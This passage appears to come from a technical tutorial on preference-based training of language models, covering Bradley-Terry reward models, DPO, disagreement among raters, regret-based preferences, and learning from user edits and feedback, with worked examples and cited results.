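| Already right | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Confidently wrong | −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

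This is the same cross-entropy loss used for the predictor, with the difference in rewards as the logit and "the winner is better" as the label. The predicted probability therefore settles at the observed share. If 73 of 100 supervisors prefer A to B, the difference in rewards settles at 1.

The reward model scores each reply separately. It takes the prompt with reply A and outputs a number, then takes the prompt with reply B and outputs another, using the same parameters. Only the loss compares the replies, by subtracting one number from the other. After training, developers can therefore use the model to score a single reply. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the method, Lambert shows that the loss takes only three lines of code, two to score the replies and one to compare the scores. He also notes that developers usually train on the pairs only once, to avoid overfitting.

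### What the pairs leave undetermined

Suppose someone adds a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every reply to prompt $x$. The loss for any pair of replies to that prompt becomes

$$-\ln \sigma\big([r_w + c(x)] - [r_l + c(x)]\big) = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The constant cancels in every pair, so the total loss stays the same even if the constant is 5 for one prompt and −200 for another. The data therefore cannot be used to determine the constant's value.

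Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. They prove that equivalent functions lead to the same best policy under the usual reinforcement learning objective. A policy only chooses among replies to the same prompt, so the constant doesn't affect its choice. However, a reward of 3 for a reply to a prompt about kettles and 2 for a reply to one about toasters doesn't show that the first reply is better, or that either is good enough to send.

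Multiplying the rewards changes the loss. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted win rate from 73% to 88%. Fitting therefore sets the size of each gap, even though each comparison gives only an order. The sizes depend on how often supervisors disagree and on the assumption that the noise is the same for every pair. They are unreliable when supervisors nearly all agree, because one vote can then change the estimate a lot. A reply that wins 99 of 100 comparisons has an estimated lead of 4.6, and one that wins 98 has a lead of 3.9. Near an even split, one vote matters much less, with 55 wins giving a lead of 0.20 and 54 giving 0.16.

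Comparisons also have to link all the replies. Suppose the shop compares A with B and C with a fourth reply, D, but never compares A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the rewards of A and B doesn't change the difference within either compared pair, so the data can't show whether A is better than C. If we draw a dot for each reply and a line for each compared pair, all the replies share one scale only if a path of lines connects every pair of dots. If the graph is in separate pieces, we can add a different constant to the rewards in each piece without changing the difference within any compared pair.

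Two items can be linked indirectly, through comparisons with other items. Bradley analyses a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons but none between versions 3 and 4. Tasters had compared both with versions 1 and 2, so the model could still place them on one scale. Its fitted strengths imply that tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4 about 62% of the time. A statistical test on the pairs that tasters did compare showed no sign of poor fit.

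A connected graph does not guarantee finite rewards. If A wins every comparison with B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so the best gap is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues give the exact condition for finite rewards, which the mathematician Lester Ford stated in 1957. However we divide the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item from the other.

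Data for reward models fail both conditions badly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that each reply typically takes part in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as replies. The graph is then a collection of isolated pairs in which every winner is undefeated. Rankings like those for InstructGPT connect the replies to one prompt, but not the replies to different prompts. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from competing language models. It had more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model took part in about 26,000 comparisons on average. Ordinary Bradley-Terry estimation works well there, but it would be hopeless for a reward model's training data if every reply had its own separate reward.

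### What shared parameters add

A neural reward model gets around this by computing all its rewards from the same parameters. Suppose that the reward depends on just three features:

$$r(x,y) = w_1\,[\text{reply is correct}] + w_2\,[\text{reply is courteous}] + w_3\,[\text{question is about returns}]$$

When supervisors prefer a correct reply about kettles to an incorrect one, training raises $w_1$, the weight on correctness, which also raises the reward of correct replies about toasters. The model can therefore score replies that nobody has compared. The weights can also stay finite even when no winning reply has ever lost a comparison, because some courteous replies win and others lose.

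Both replies in a pair answer the same question, so the third feature has the same value for both and cancels. The gradient on $w_3$ is therefore zero, and the weight stays at its initial value. A real network doesn't separate its features so neatly, and an update meant to raise the reward for courtesy may also shift the rewards of all replies to some prompts. That shift is a side effect of training and doesn't reflect anything the supervisors told the model. Sharing parameters lets the model generalise about what makes one reply better than another, but gives it no evidence of whether the replies to one prompt are better on the whole than the replies to another.

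Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network can recover the true differences in reward as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward varies smoothly with the network's representation of the text and few pairs are very lopsided. They also tried comparing replies to different prompts, which would connect the graph. Reward models trained on these pairs chose better replies than models trained on ordinary pairs. Most of the gain seems to have come from variety, because two replies to the same prompt are often very similar. The advantage of using different prompts shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten replies to a prompt. However, the preferences came from other reward models, which give every reply a numerical score, so any two replies can be compared. A person might find it much harder to say whether a good answer about kettles is better than a fair answer about toasters.

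### Training the policy directly on pairs

The InstructGPT procedure uses the pairs to train a reward model, then uses that model to train the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model by expressing the reward in terms of the policy.

The derivation starts from the usual objective. For a single prompt, a policy $\pi$ with starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ should maximise the average of

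$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over the replies it writes. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best, substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

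The formula is not much use for finding the policy, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. But taking logarithms and rearranging it gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. It is a constant $c(x)$ of the kind that cancels in the pairwise loss, so the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt doesn't contain it. Putting that difference into the loss, with the policy in training in place of the best policy, gives

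$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss is still $-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, but the reward is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's current probability under the policy and its probability when training began. The gradient raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the same weight $1-p$ as before, multiplied by $\beta$. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight $1-p$, the model could degenerate.

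With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has doubled the probability of reply A and halved that of reply B has a reward gap of $0.1 \times \ln 4 = 0.14$, which gives A a 53% chance of winning. To match the supervisors' 73%, the gap has to be 1, so the odds of A against B must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Modest increases in token probabilities can produce this growth, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If reply A had 40 tokens and B's probability stayed the same, raising the probability of each token in A by 28% would be enough. The loss also falls if both replies become less probable, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor.

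Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the usual reinforcement learning for sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists DPO's advantages as simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO still depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. If reply A wins every comparison with B, the best gap between their rewards is infinite, and the loss keeps pushing B's probability towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Sun and colleagues note that other researchers have identified this as a cause of overfitting.

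### One scale for people who disagree

Using a single reward per reply means assuming that there is one scale of quality and that disagreement is noise around it, but raters can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose three raters at the shop compare the same replies. The first wants the question answered, the second cares most about courtesy, and the third wants customers to rely on the official rules.

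| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants an answer | A | B | C |
| Wants courtesy | B | C | A |
| Wants official rules | C | A | B |

Each of the three raters is consistent, but two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences are intransitive.

No three numbers can reproduce this circle, since they would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. Training on all nine judgments gives the three replies equal rewards. Every judgment then pushes with a strength of 0.5, and the pushes cancel because each reply has three wins and three losses. The loss is convex in the rewards, so this balance point is its minimum. Hamilton and colleagues explain more generally that, for a given set of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry estimates depend only on how many each item has won. Here, each reply has won three.

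The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, but the actual share is 67%. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as a coin toss. A model that gave each pair its own probability would reach 0.637. More judgments from the same mix of raters would make no difference. Someone who saw only the rewards would conclude that the raters have no preference between the replies, although each rater has a clear one.

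Equal rewards might be a reasonable compromise in such a symmetrical case, but the result also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the shop collects. Suppose it collects three times as many comparisons of A and B as of the other pairs, with every majority still two to one. The fitted rewards then put A first, C 0.19 below it and B 0.39 below it. The raters' opinions haven't changed, but the extra comparisons with B have given A more wins, so A now gets a higher reward than C even though most raters prefer C to A.

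Pooling judgments can also hide disagreement when the preferences aren't circular. Bradley describes an example from his 1952 paper with Terry in which two judges each compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, judging every pair of diets five times.

| Diet | Wins with judge 1 (of 10) | Wins with judge 2 (of 10) | Pooled wins (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
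| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The pooled wins look like chance, since differences at least this large would arise more than half the time if nobody could tell the diets apart. But the judges disagreed sharply about diet 1, and a disagreement that large would arise only about 1% of the time if they shared the same tastes. These probabilities are approximate because each judge made only 15 comparisons. Thurstone had warned about such splits in 1927, writing that pooling is safe if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of an item.

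It is less clear how common such splits are in data for language models. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert says that preferences can be intransitive when the material is complex, but he gives no figures. He also lists what a single reward has to summarise, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, and the labeller's own culture. Bradley reports that his model usually fits well in food research and consumer tests. When it doesn't, one of the items often has a characteristic that the others lack, which affects the judgments in which it appears. Replies to open-ended questions differ in many such ways, so his findings may not apply to them. Food researchers could at least detect a bad fit because they had many judgments of each pair, but a developer with one judgment per pair can't tell a split among the raters from random error.

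### Whether reward models need Bradley-Terry

According to Sun and colleagues, applying Bradley-Terry to labellers' judgments requires every reply to have a definite true quality, which each labeller perceives with some bias. The difference between a labeller's biases towards two replies must follow the logistic curve, independently of the prompt, the replies and the labeller. On this reading, a 73% chance of choosing A means that 73% of labellers would choose it, whereas Thurstone began with one person who chooses A 73% of the time. The three raters above violate the independence requirement because the second has the same bias towards courtesy on every prompt.

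Sun and colleagues then argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several replies only has to put them in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work. This allows a simpler method, in which every reply that won its comparison gets the label 1 and every reply that lost gets 0. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and that one reply, so the loss no longer depends on the difference between two replies' rewards. The classifier's logit serves as the reward.

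Unlike the absolute labels of the previous section, these labels depend on which reply each one was compared with. An excellent reply gets a 0 if it was compared with a slightly better one. Each pair also gives its prompt one 1 and one 0, so the labels for every prompt average 0.5, whether its replies were good or bad. The classifier therefore learns no more than a Bradley-Terry model does about how replies to different prompts compare.

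In more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models. For each test, a reward model picked one reply out of 500, and a "golden" reward model scored the choice. Golden models also supplied the training labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers' scores fell less as errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human data probably contain more errors than that. Two InstructGPT labellers agreed about 73% of the time, which would mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time if every pair of replies had a right answer and the labellers' mistakes were independent.

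The simulated labellers made errors according to the logistic function of the difference in reward, so the data met the Bradley-Terry assumption exactly. This makes it more surprising that the classifiers did better in most conditions. Because the errors were simulated this way, the experiment does not test whether people meet that assumption.

The order of the rewards is enough to pick the best reply from a list, but the usual objective for reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to write three replies with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy under this objective writes the top reply 67% of the time. If the rewards were 0, 1 and 10, the order would be the same, but the best policy would write the top reply almost every time.

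### Reward or regret

The judgments so far have concerned finished replies, but researchers first trained reward models of this kind on behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as short clips of a simulated robot. They usually assume that a person adds up the rewards for the steps in each clip and tends to prefer the clip with the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, give an example where this seems wrong. A character loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. It takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away in the other. Both clips add up to −2, so under the usual assumption, people would choose each clip half the time.

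People may instead judge by regret, which is how much worse a clip's decisions are than the best ones available. The steps towards the goal have no regret, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the character has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The logistic function converts this difference into a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

The human evidence comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). There, the regret model described people's choices better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards learned with it matched people's aims more closely. The evidence is fairly narrow because the paper left tests with deep neural networks to future work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts the finding but notes that summed reward remains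 attractive because it makes learning simpler and much research already relies on it.

Knox and colleagues asked what happens when people judge by regret but the model is trained as if they judged by summed reward. The loss is the same, but the model learns each step's advantage instead of its reward. The advantage measures how far a step falls short of the best one available, so it is zero for the best step and negative for every other. A policy trained to optimality with exact advantages as rewards is still optimal for the original task, which may explain why the usual method works as well as it does.

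Learned advantages are not exact, however, and the free constant can cause problems. When two clips have the same number of steps, adding 0.1 to the learned advantage of every step leaves the loss unchanged. But a policy trained to maximize the sum of these values could then get a higher total by wandering forever than by reaching the goal. If the constant is −0.1 instead, the policy may end the task as soon as it can. In simulations with small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues reduced this problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, which brings the constant closer to zero. Choosing the step with the highest learned advantage avoided the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change which step is highest.

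For a single reply that ends the conversation, regret and summed reward predict the same preferences, since both replies start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. They can differ in longer conversations. Suppose a fourth draft contains a question about whether the customer bought the kettle online. The question doesn't help her yet, but a supervisor may prefer this draft because of the answer it makes possible. Developers normally train language models to maximise the reward of each reply without considering later turns. This would be short-sighted if the learned number were an ordinary reward. If it is an advantage, as Knox and colleagues suggest, it already reflects where the reply leads, so choosing the highest number at each turn is correct.

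## How one correction serves as a label, a preference and a cost

The shop also collects training data without asking for it. Whenever the supervisor edits a draft before sending it, the shop logs the customer's message $x$, the draft $y$ and the text she sent, $y'$. The shop can use this record in three ways.

When a user edits a reply $y$ into $y'$, a learning system can treat $y'$ as a target text and fine-tune the policy on it. This assumes that $y'$ is a good reply. The system can also record the preference "$y'$ is better than $y$" and train on the pair, which assumes only that the edit was an improvement. Or it can measure how much the user changed and use that as a cost for $y$, which the policy learns to reduce. This works only if the amount of editing reflects the size of the fault.

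The usual measure of editing is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the draft gives

$$c = \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance between } y \text{ and } y'}{\text{number of tokens in } y}$$

If a draft has 40 tokens, changing "60" to "30" has a cost of 1/40, or 0.025. The cost can exceed 1 if the supervisor deletes everything and writes something longer.

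### Four edits that test the assumptions

Suppose a customer asks how to clean her kettle. The draft tells her always to rinse the electrical base under the tap, and the supervisor changes "always" to "never". The corrected text is a good target and clearly better than the draft, but the cost is 0.025, the same as for a misplaced comma. Training a policy to reduce this cost would do almost nothing to stop it from giving dangerous advice. Fine-tuning has a milder version of the problem, since "never" is only one of 40 equally weighted tokens. DPO does better because its loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two texts. The terms for the tokens before the changed word are identical, so they cancel. The terms for the later tokens cancel only partly, because those tokens follow different words.

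Now suppose a draft is accurate and polite, but the supervisor likes short sentences and rewrites 30 of its 40 tokens. The cost is 0.75, or 30 times the cost of the dangerous error. Her version is a good target for replies that she herself sends. If a colleague likes long sentences and edits drafts accordingly, the colleague's targets and preferences will conflict with hers.

The supervisor may also leave an edit half finished, for example by correcting the return limit but not a clumsy sentence. The edited text is then better than the draft but still a poor target, and the cost is too low because it counts only the changes she made. If the software saves the text while she is mid-sentence, even the preference may be wrong.

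Finally, she may send a draft without reading it. The cost is then zero, as if the reply were perfect. The preference has no effect, because the winner and the loser are the same text and their updates cancel. Using the draft as a label mostly teaches the policy to keep writing as it already does. If the policy samples its drafts, a large set of unread drafts contains each mistake about as often as the policy already makes it, so they mainly dilute the real corrections. If the policy always writes its most probable reply, training on unread drafts makes it more certain of its mistakes.

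| Edit | $y'$ as a target | "$y'$ is better than $y$" | Amount of editing as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word fix of a dangerous error | Good, but the fix has little weight | Correct | Far too low |
| Long rewrite for style | Good for this supervisor | Correct for this supervisor | Too high |
| Half-finished edit | Poor | Usually correct | Too low |
| Unedited reply that nobody read | Repeats any mistakes | No information | Zero, whatever the quality |

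Unedited texts can make up much of the data. Human editors checked the machine translations used in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) and left 57% of the Russian training examples unchanged, but only 6% of the German ones. An unedited text that someone has checked is as useful as a confirmed prediction, so the shop should log whether the supervisor opened each draft.

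### When edits fit the Bradley-Terry model

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse all three uses mathematically. They describe the user by the probability $q(y' \mid x, y)$ that she turns draft $y$ into $y'$. Their best policy, $\pi^*$, minimises the expected edit cost $c(x,y)$ plus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. It therefore has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with minus the cost as the reward. The main assumption, which they call the balance equation, links the user to this policy:

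$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the best policy is four times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users must be four times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to change $y'$ into $y$.

Two given texts can end up as a pair in the logs in two ways. Either the policy writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the policy writes $y'$ and the user changes it to $y$. Leaving out $x$ for brevity, the odds in favour of the first are

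$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} \cdot \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)} = e^{[c(y) - c(y')]/\beta}$$

The first step uses the balance equation, and the second uses the formula for $\pi^*$, which makes the starting probabilities cancel. Odds of $e^z$ correspond to a probability of $\sigma(z)$, so the edits follow the Bradley-Terry model with $-c/\beta$ as the reward. This justifies training on edits with DPO, even though the user wrote one of the two texts, whereas the policy usually writes both in ordinary preference data.

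Misra and colleagues show that the balance equation can hold by constructing an artificial user who favours the best reply and otherwise picks one at random, so this user sometimes replaces the best reply with a worse one. A real supervisor would hardly ever change "never" to "always" in the kettle example, but the equation requires her to do so quite often. The two texts differ in cost by about 0.025. With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values the team tried for DPO, the probability of the right order is $\sigma(0.25)$, or 56%. So in 44 of every 100 logged pairs of these texts, the supervisor would have introduced the dangerous advice. A smaller $\beta$ would lower this number, but the same $\beta$ has to fit every pair, including long rewrites, and supervisors with different tastes do reverse each other's long rewrites. The assumption that the equation holds is least plausible where edit distance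 is a poor measure of harm.

### How much data each use needs

Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning it directly into the best reply. They prove that a round of editing multiplies the distance between the distribution of texts and the best policy by at most $1-\gamma$. If the distance starts at 0.5, it falls to at most 0.05 with $\gamma = 0.9$, but it may only fall to 0.45 with $\gamma = 0.1$.

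Fine-tuning trains the policy to write like the edited texts, so the policy reproduces any error that remains in them. More data brings the policy closer to those texts but doesn't reduce that error. Fine-tuning is the best choice when the remaining error is small enough for the developer to accept, either because users edit thoroughly or because the drafts were nearly right.

The bound for DPO has no such floor, and it depends on coverage rather than $\gamma$. Coverage is roughly how well the logged pairs reveal the differences between the policies that training could produce. DPO needs relatively few edits when those policies all stay close to the starting one. The bound gets worse quickly if they can move far away, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward gaps, so even a big change in the gap hardly affects the predicted preference.

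Learning from costs means training a model to predict the edit cost of a draft, then using reinforcement learning to reduce it. The proof for this method doesn't use the balance equation. The method is the most efficient of the three when the other two do badly, the cost follows a simple rule, and the starting policy already writes good replies fairly often. The data requirement grows with the average, over the starting policy's replies, of

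$$\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

For example, if the best policy always writes a reply that the starting policy writes 1% of the time, this average is $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$. At 10%, it would be 10.

In all three cases, halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many edits. These are upper limits on the data needed, so they suggest which method to try but don't prove that one will beat another. They also measure success by edit cost together with the penalty for drift, so they can't show whether a low edit cost means good replies.

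### Results with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on writing summaries and emails. The source documents for each task came from four domains, each with a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, wrote the drafts without being given the list or the domain's name. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user and edited each draft to fit the list. A thorough editor applied every preference, and a partial editor applied a random selection each time. Each kind of editor produced 20,000 training edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails.

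Each trained policy then wrote 200 new texts for a thorough editor, regardless of which kind of editor had supplied its training data. The table gives the average edit cost over three runs, where lower is better. "Combined loss" means the DPO loss plus a multiple of the fine-tuning loss. "Choosing between policies" means keeping the fine-tuned, DPO and combined policies and picking one for each request. The selection rule favours policies whose past drafts needed little editing, but also gives rarely tried ones a chance.

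| Method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, fine-tuning on summaries worked much better with thorough editors than with partial ones. DPO's lead with partial editors, 0.83 to 0.93, is weak evidence because the fine-tuning result varied by ±0.19 between runs. The lead disappeared when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the test user instead, with 0.77 for fine-tuning and 0.78 for DPO. On emails, DPO clearly beat fine-tuning with partial editors, but it was also ahead with thorough ones, so partial editing can't be the whole explanation.

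The theory does not explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when the editors were thorough. The DPO and combined policies also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The team cut off such repetition in every method's outputs before scoring them.

The combined loss was far ahead on summaries, but on emails with thorough editors it only tied with DPO. With partial editors it was no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have given fine-tuning the wrong weight. They chose the weight by how well the policy predicted held-out edits, which may be a poor guide to how much editing its own drafts will need. Choosing between policies avoided the worst failures, but its largest shortfall from the best method was 0.159, almost the same as the combined loss's 0.161. The team never ran the method that learns from costs, because it was too difficult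 to implement.

The simulated users make this a favourable test. They read every draft, never get tired, and edit to satisfy preferences that are mostly about style. A partial editor skips some preferences but fully applies the others, unlike someone who stops in the middle of a sentence. Because the hidden list defines what a good text is, the experiment never includes a dangerous error that takes one word to fix.

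### Why fine-tuning came first in translation

The translation industry has long had human editors correct machine output before publication. Developers who trained models on this work usually kept the edited version and discarded the machine translation. Berger and colleagues kept both, arguing that an editor who rewrites a translation must think the new version is better, so the pair already records a preference.

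They trained a multilingual language model on 7,000 edited translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. Since every pair appears in only one order, DPO would push the gap between the two texts towards infinity. They therefore used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap:

$$L = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

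With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss is lowest at $h = 5$ and rises again if the texts move further apart.

Fine-tuning on the edits alone also made the faulty translations more likely, because the two versions share most of their words. The same would happen with the shop's replies. Suppose fine-tuning triples the combined probability of the words before the return limit, raises the probability of "30" from 0.30 to 0.40 and lowers that of "60" from 0.50 to 0.40. If the probabilities of the later words don't change, the corrected reply becomes 4 times as likely, but the faulty one also becomes 2.4 times as likely.

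Preference training alone has the opposite weakness, because it can widen the gap while making both texts less likely. In the German experiment, IPO lowered the probability of the edited translations as well as the faulty ones. In the Russian experiment, the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source text, and IPO barely fixed this because it only taught the model which of two translations to prefer.

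| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning on edits | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |

These scores come from XCOMET-XXL, a model that rates translations. Fine-tuning first made good translations likely, and IPO then separated them from the faulty ones. A combined loss in the second stage gave slightly higher scores, 97.6 and 94.8. Berger and colleagues did no human evaluation, and they used a smaller version of the same model to decide when to stop training. However, scores from a different rating model were broadly consistent with these results.

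This may also be why the combined loss did so well on summaries for Misra and colleagues. The fine-tuning term stops the probability of the edited text from falling, while the preference term keeps the probability of the draft low.

### Corrections that use information the model lacks

An excellent corrected reply can still be a bad training target if it relies on information the policy doesn't have. Suppose the customer phoned yesterday and the supervisor agreed to extend her return limit to 45 days. The supervisor then adds "as we agreed on the phone" to the draft. The policy's input contains only the customer's message and the shop's rules, so training on this reply teaches the policy to make up phone calls. Training on the preference pair teaches the same thing, and the edit cost penalises the draft for leaving out information that wasn't in the input.

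Doctors often make such edits. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 notes that a commercial product had drafted from doctor-patient conversations. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. These changes may still be accurate, since a doctor may know of a test result or a conversation that wasn't in the input.

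Because these records are private, the training experiment used hospital notes from a public research database. Three small language models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written. After fine-tuning on the edited summaries, all three models wrote summaries closer to the clinicians', but they also made up more information. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

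Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 split each edit into the smallest changes with a single purpose, check each change against the patient's notes, and undo the unsupported ones. Fine-tuning on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they found the untrained models' summaries better supported by the notes than those from models trained on the raw edits. Models trained on the filtered edits were at least as good as the untrained ones in nine of the ten.

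In a check on one model's drafts, the filter's judgments about whether the notes supported a change matched those of clinicians 78% of the time. It was much worse at separating personal taste from general improvements, matching experts on only 13 of 25 changes, though the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. Also removing the edits the filter classed as personal reduced the gains for two of the models, so some of those edits were probably useful to everyone.

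Splitting edits by purpose could also help with the cost. Instead of counting tokens, the shop could charge $10 for a change that fixes dangerous advice and one cent for a change of style, though someone would have to set those prices.

### Edits and accepted suggestions in coding tools

Programmers often make half-finished edits. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,600 snapshots of edits by 1,141 developers to code suggestions they had accepted. The editing software saved a snapshot whenever a developer paused for one second. Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion. When the first edit adapted the code to the developer's needs, the next edit removed the code 23% of the time. A system that recorded each first edit as an improved version would often learn from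 code that the developer was about to delete. The suggestions came from models of 2024 and early 2025, so developers may abandon fewer suggestions from current models.

Some deployed tools learn from whether the user accepts a suggestion instead of from the edited text. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the code editor Cursor does this for Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions of the model several times a day and uses reinforcement learning to train it on what users accept and reject. Acceptance is an absolute label on one suggestion, so this method needs neither a pair of suggestions to compare nor a corrected text. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning to train Copilot's next-edit model.

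Systems often record a rejection when the user simply doesn't respond. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a small-scale system of this kind, which records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 11 seconds reading a good suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it. In the shop's edit logs, inaction counts as approval instead, because a draft that nobody edits has a cost of zero.

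Acceptance also doesn't show that the code was good, since programmers abandoned 31% of what they accepted within 15 minutes. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new model and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Counting the characters programmers keep is a better measure, although longer suggestions can raise the count through length alone.

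### Turning written feedback into revisions

The supervisor could also explain what is wrong and leave the rewriting to a model, which takes less skill than writing a good reply. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). A model wrote a summary, a person wrote feedback on it, and the model produced 20 revisions. The researchers converted the feedback and the revisions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and kept the revision closest to the feedback. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

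With feedback on only 100 summaries, the fine-tuned model's summaries beat those by the posts' own writers 51% of the time. However, a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries did so 44% of the time. When the two models were compared directly, the one trained on revisions won 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, so the evidence that the feedback itself helped is fairly weak. Only the largest models of the time could follow feedback. When told to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got the result exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%.

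A revision of this kind can serve as a target or the winner of a pair, just like the supervisor's own edit, but the model may have misunderstood her. Choosing the revision closest in meaning to her feedback doesn't rule this out. If she writes "the limit is 30 days, not 60", a reply that mentions both figures may be closer to her comment than one that gives only the right limit.

Later work uses the feedback more directly. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a policy to write replies that match a given piece of feedback, without converting the feedback into a score. The policy learns first from a fixed set of examples and then from its own new replies. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, provides the feedback. It discusses the merits of short stories by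 the much smaller Qwen3-8B and then scores each one out of 100. Its scores for the same story typically vary by 4 or 5 points. A second experiment applies the approach to plans for AI safety research.

### Inferring what the user wants

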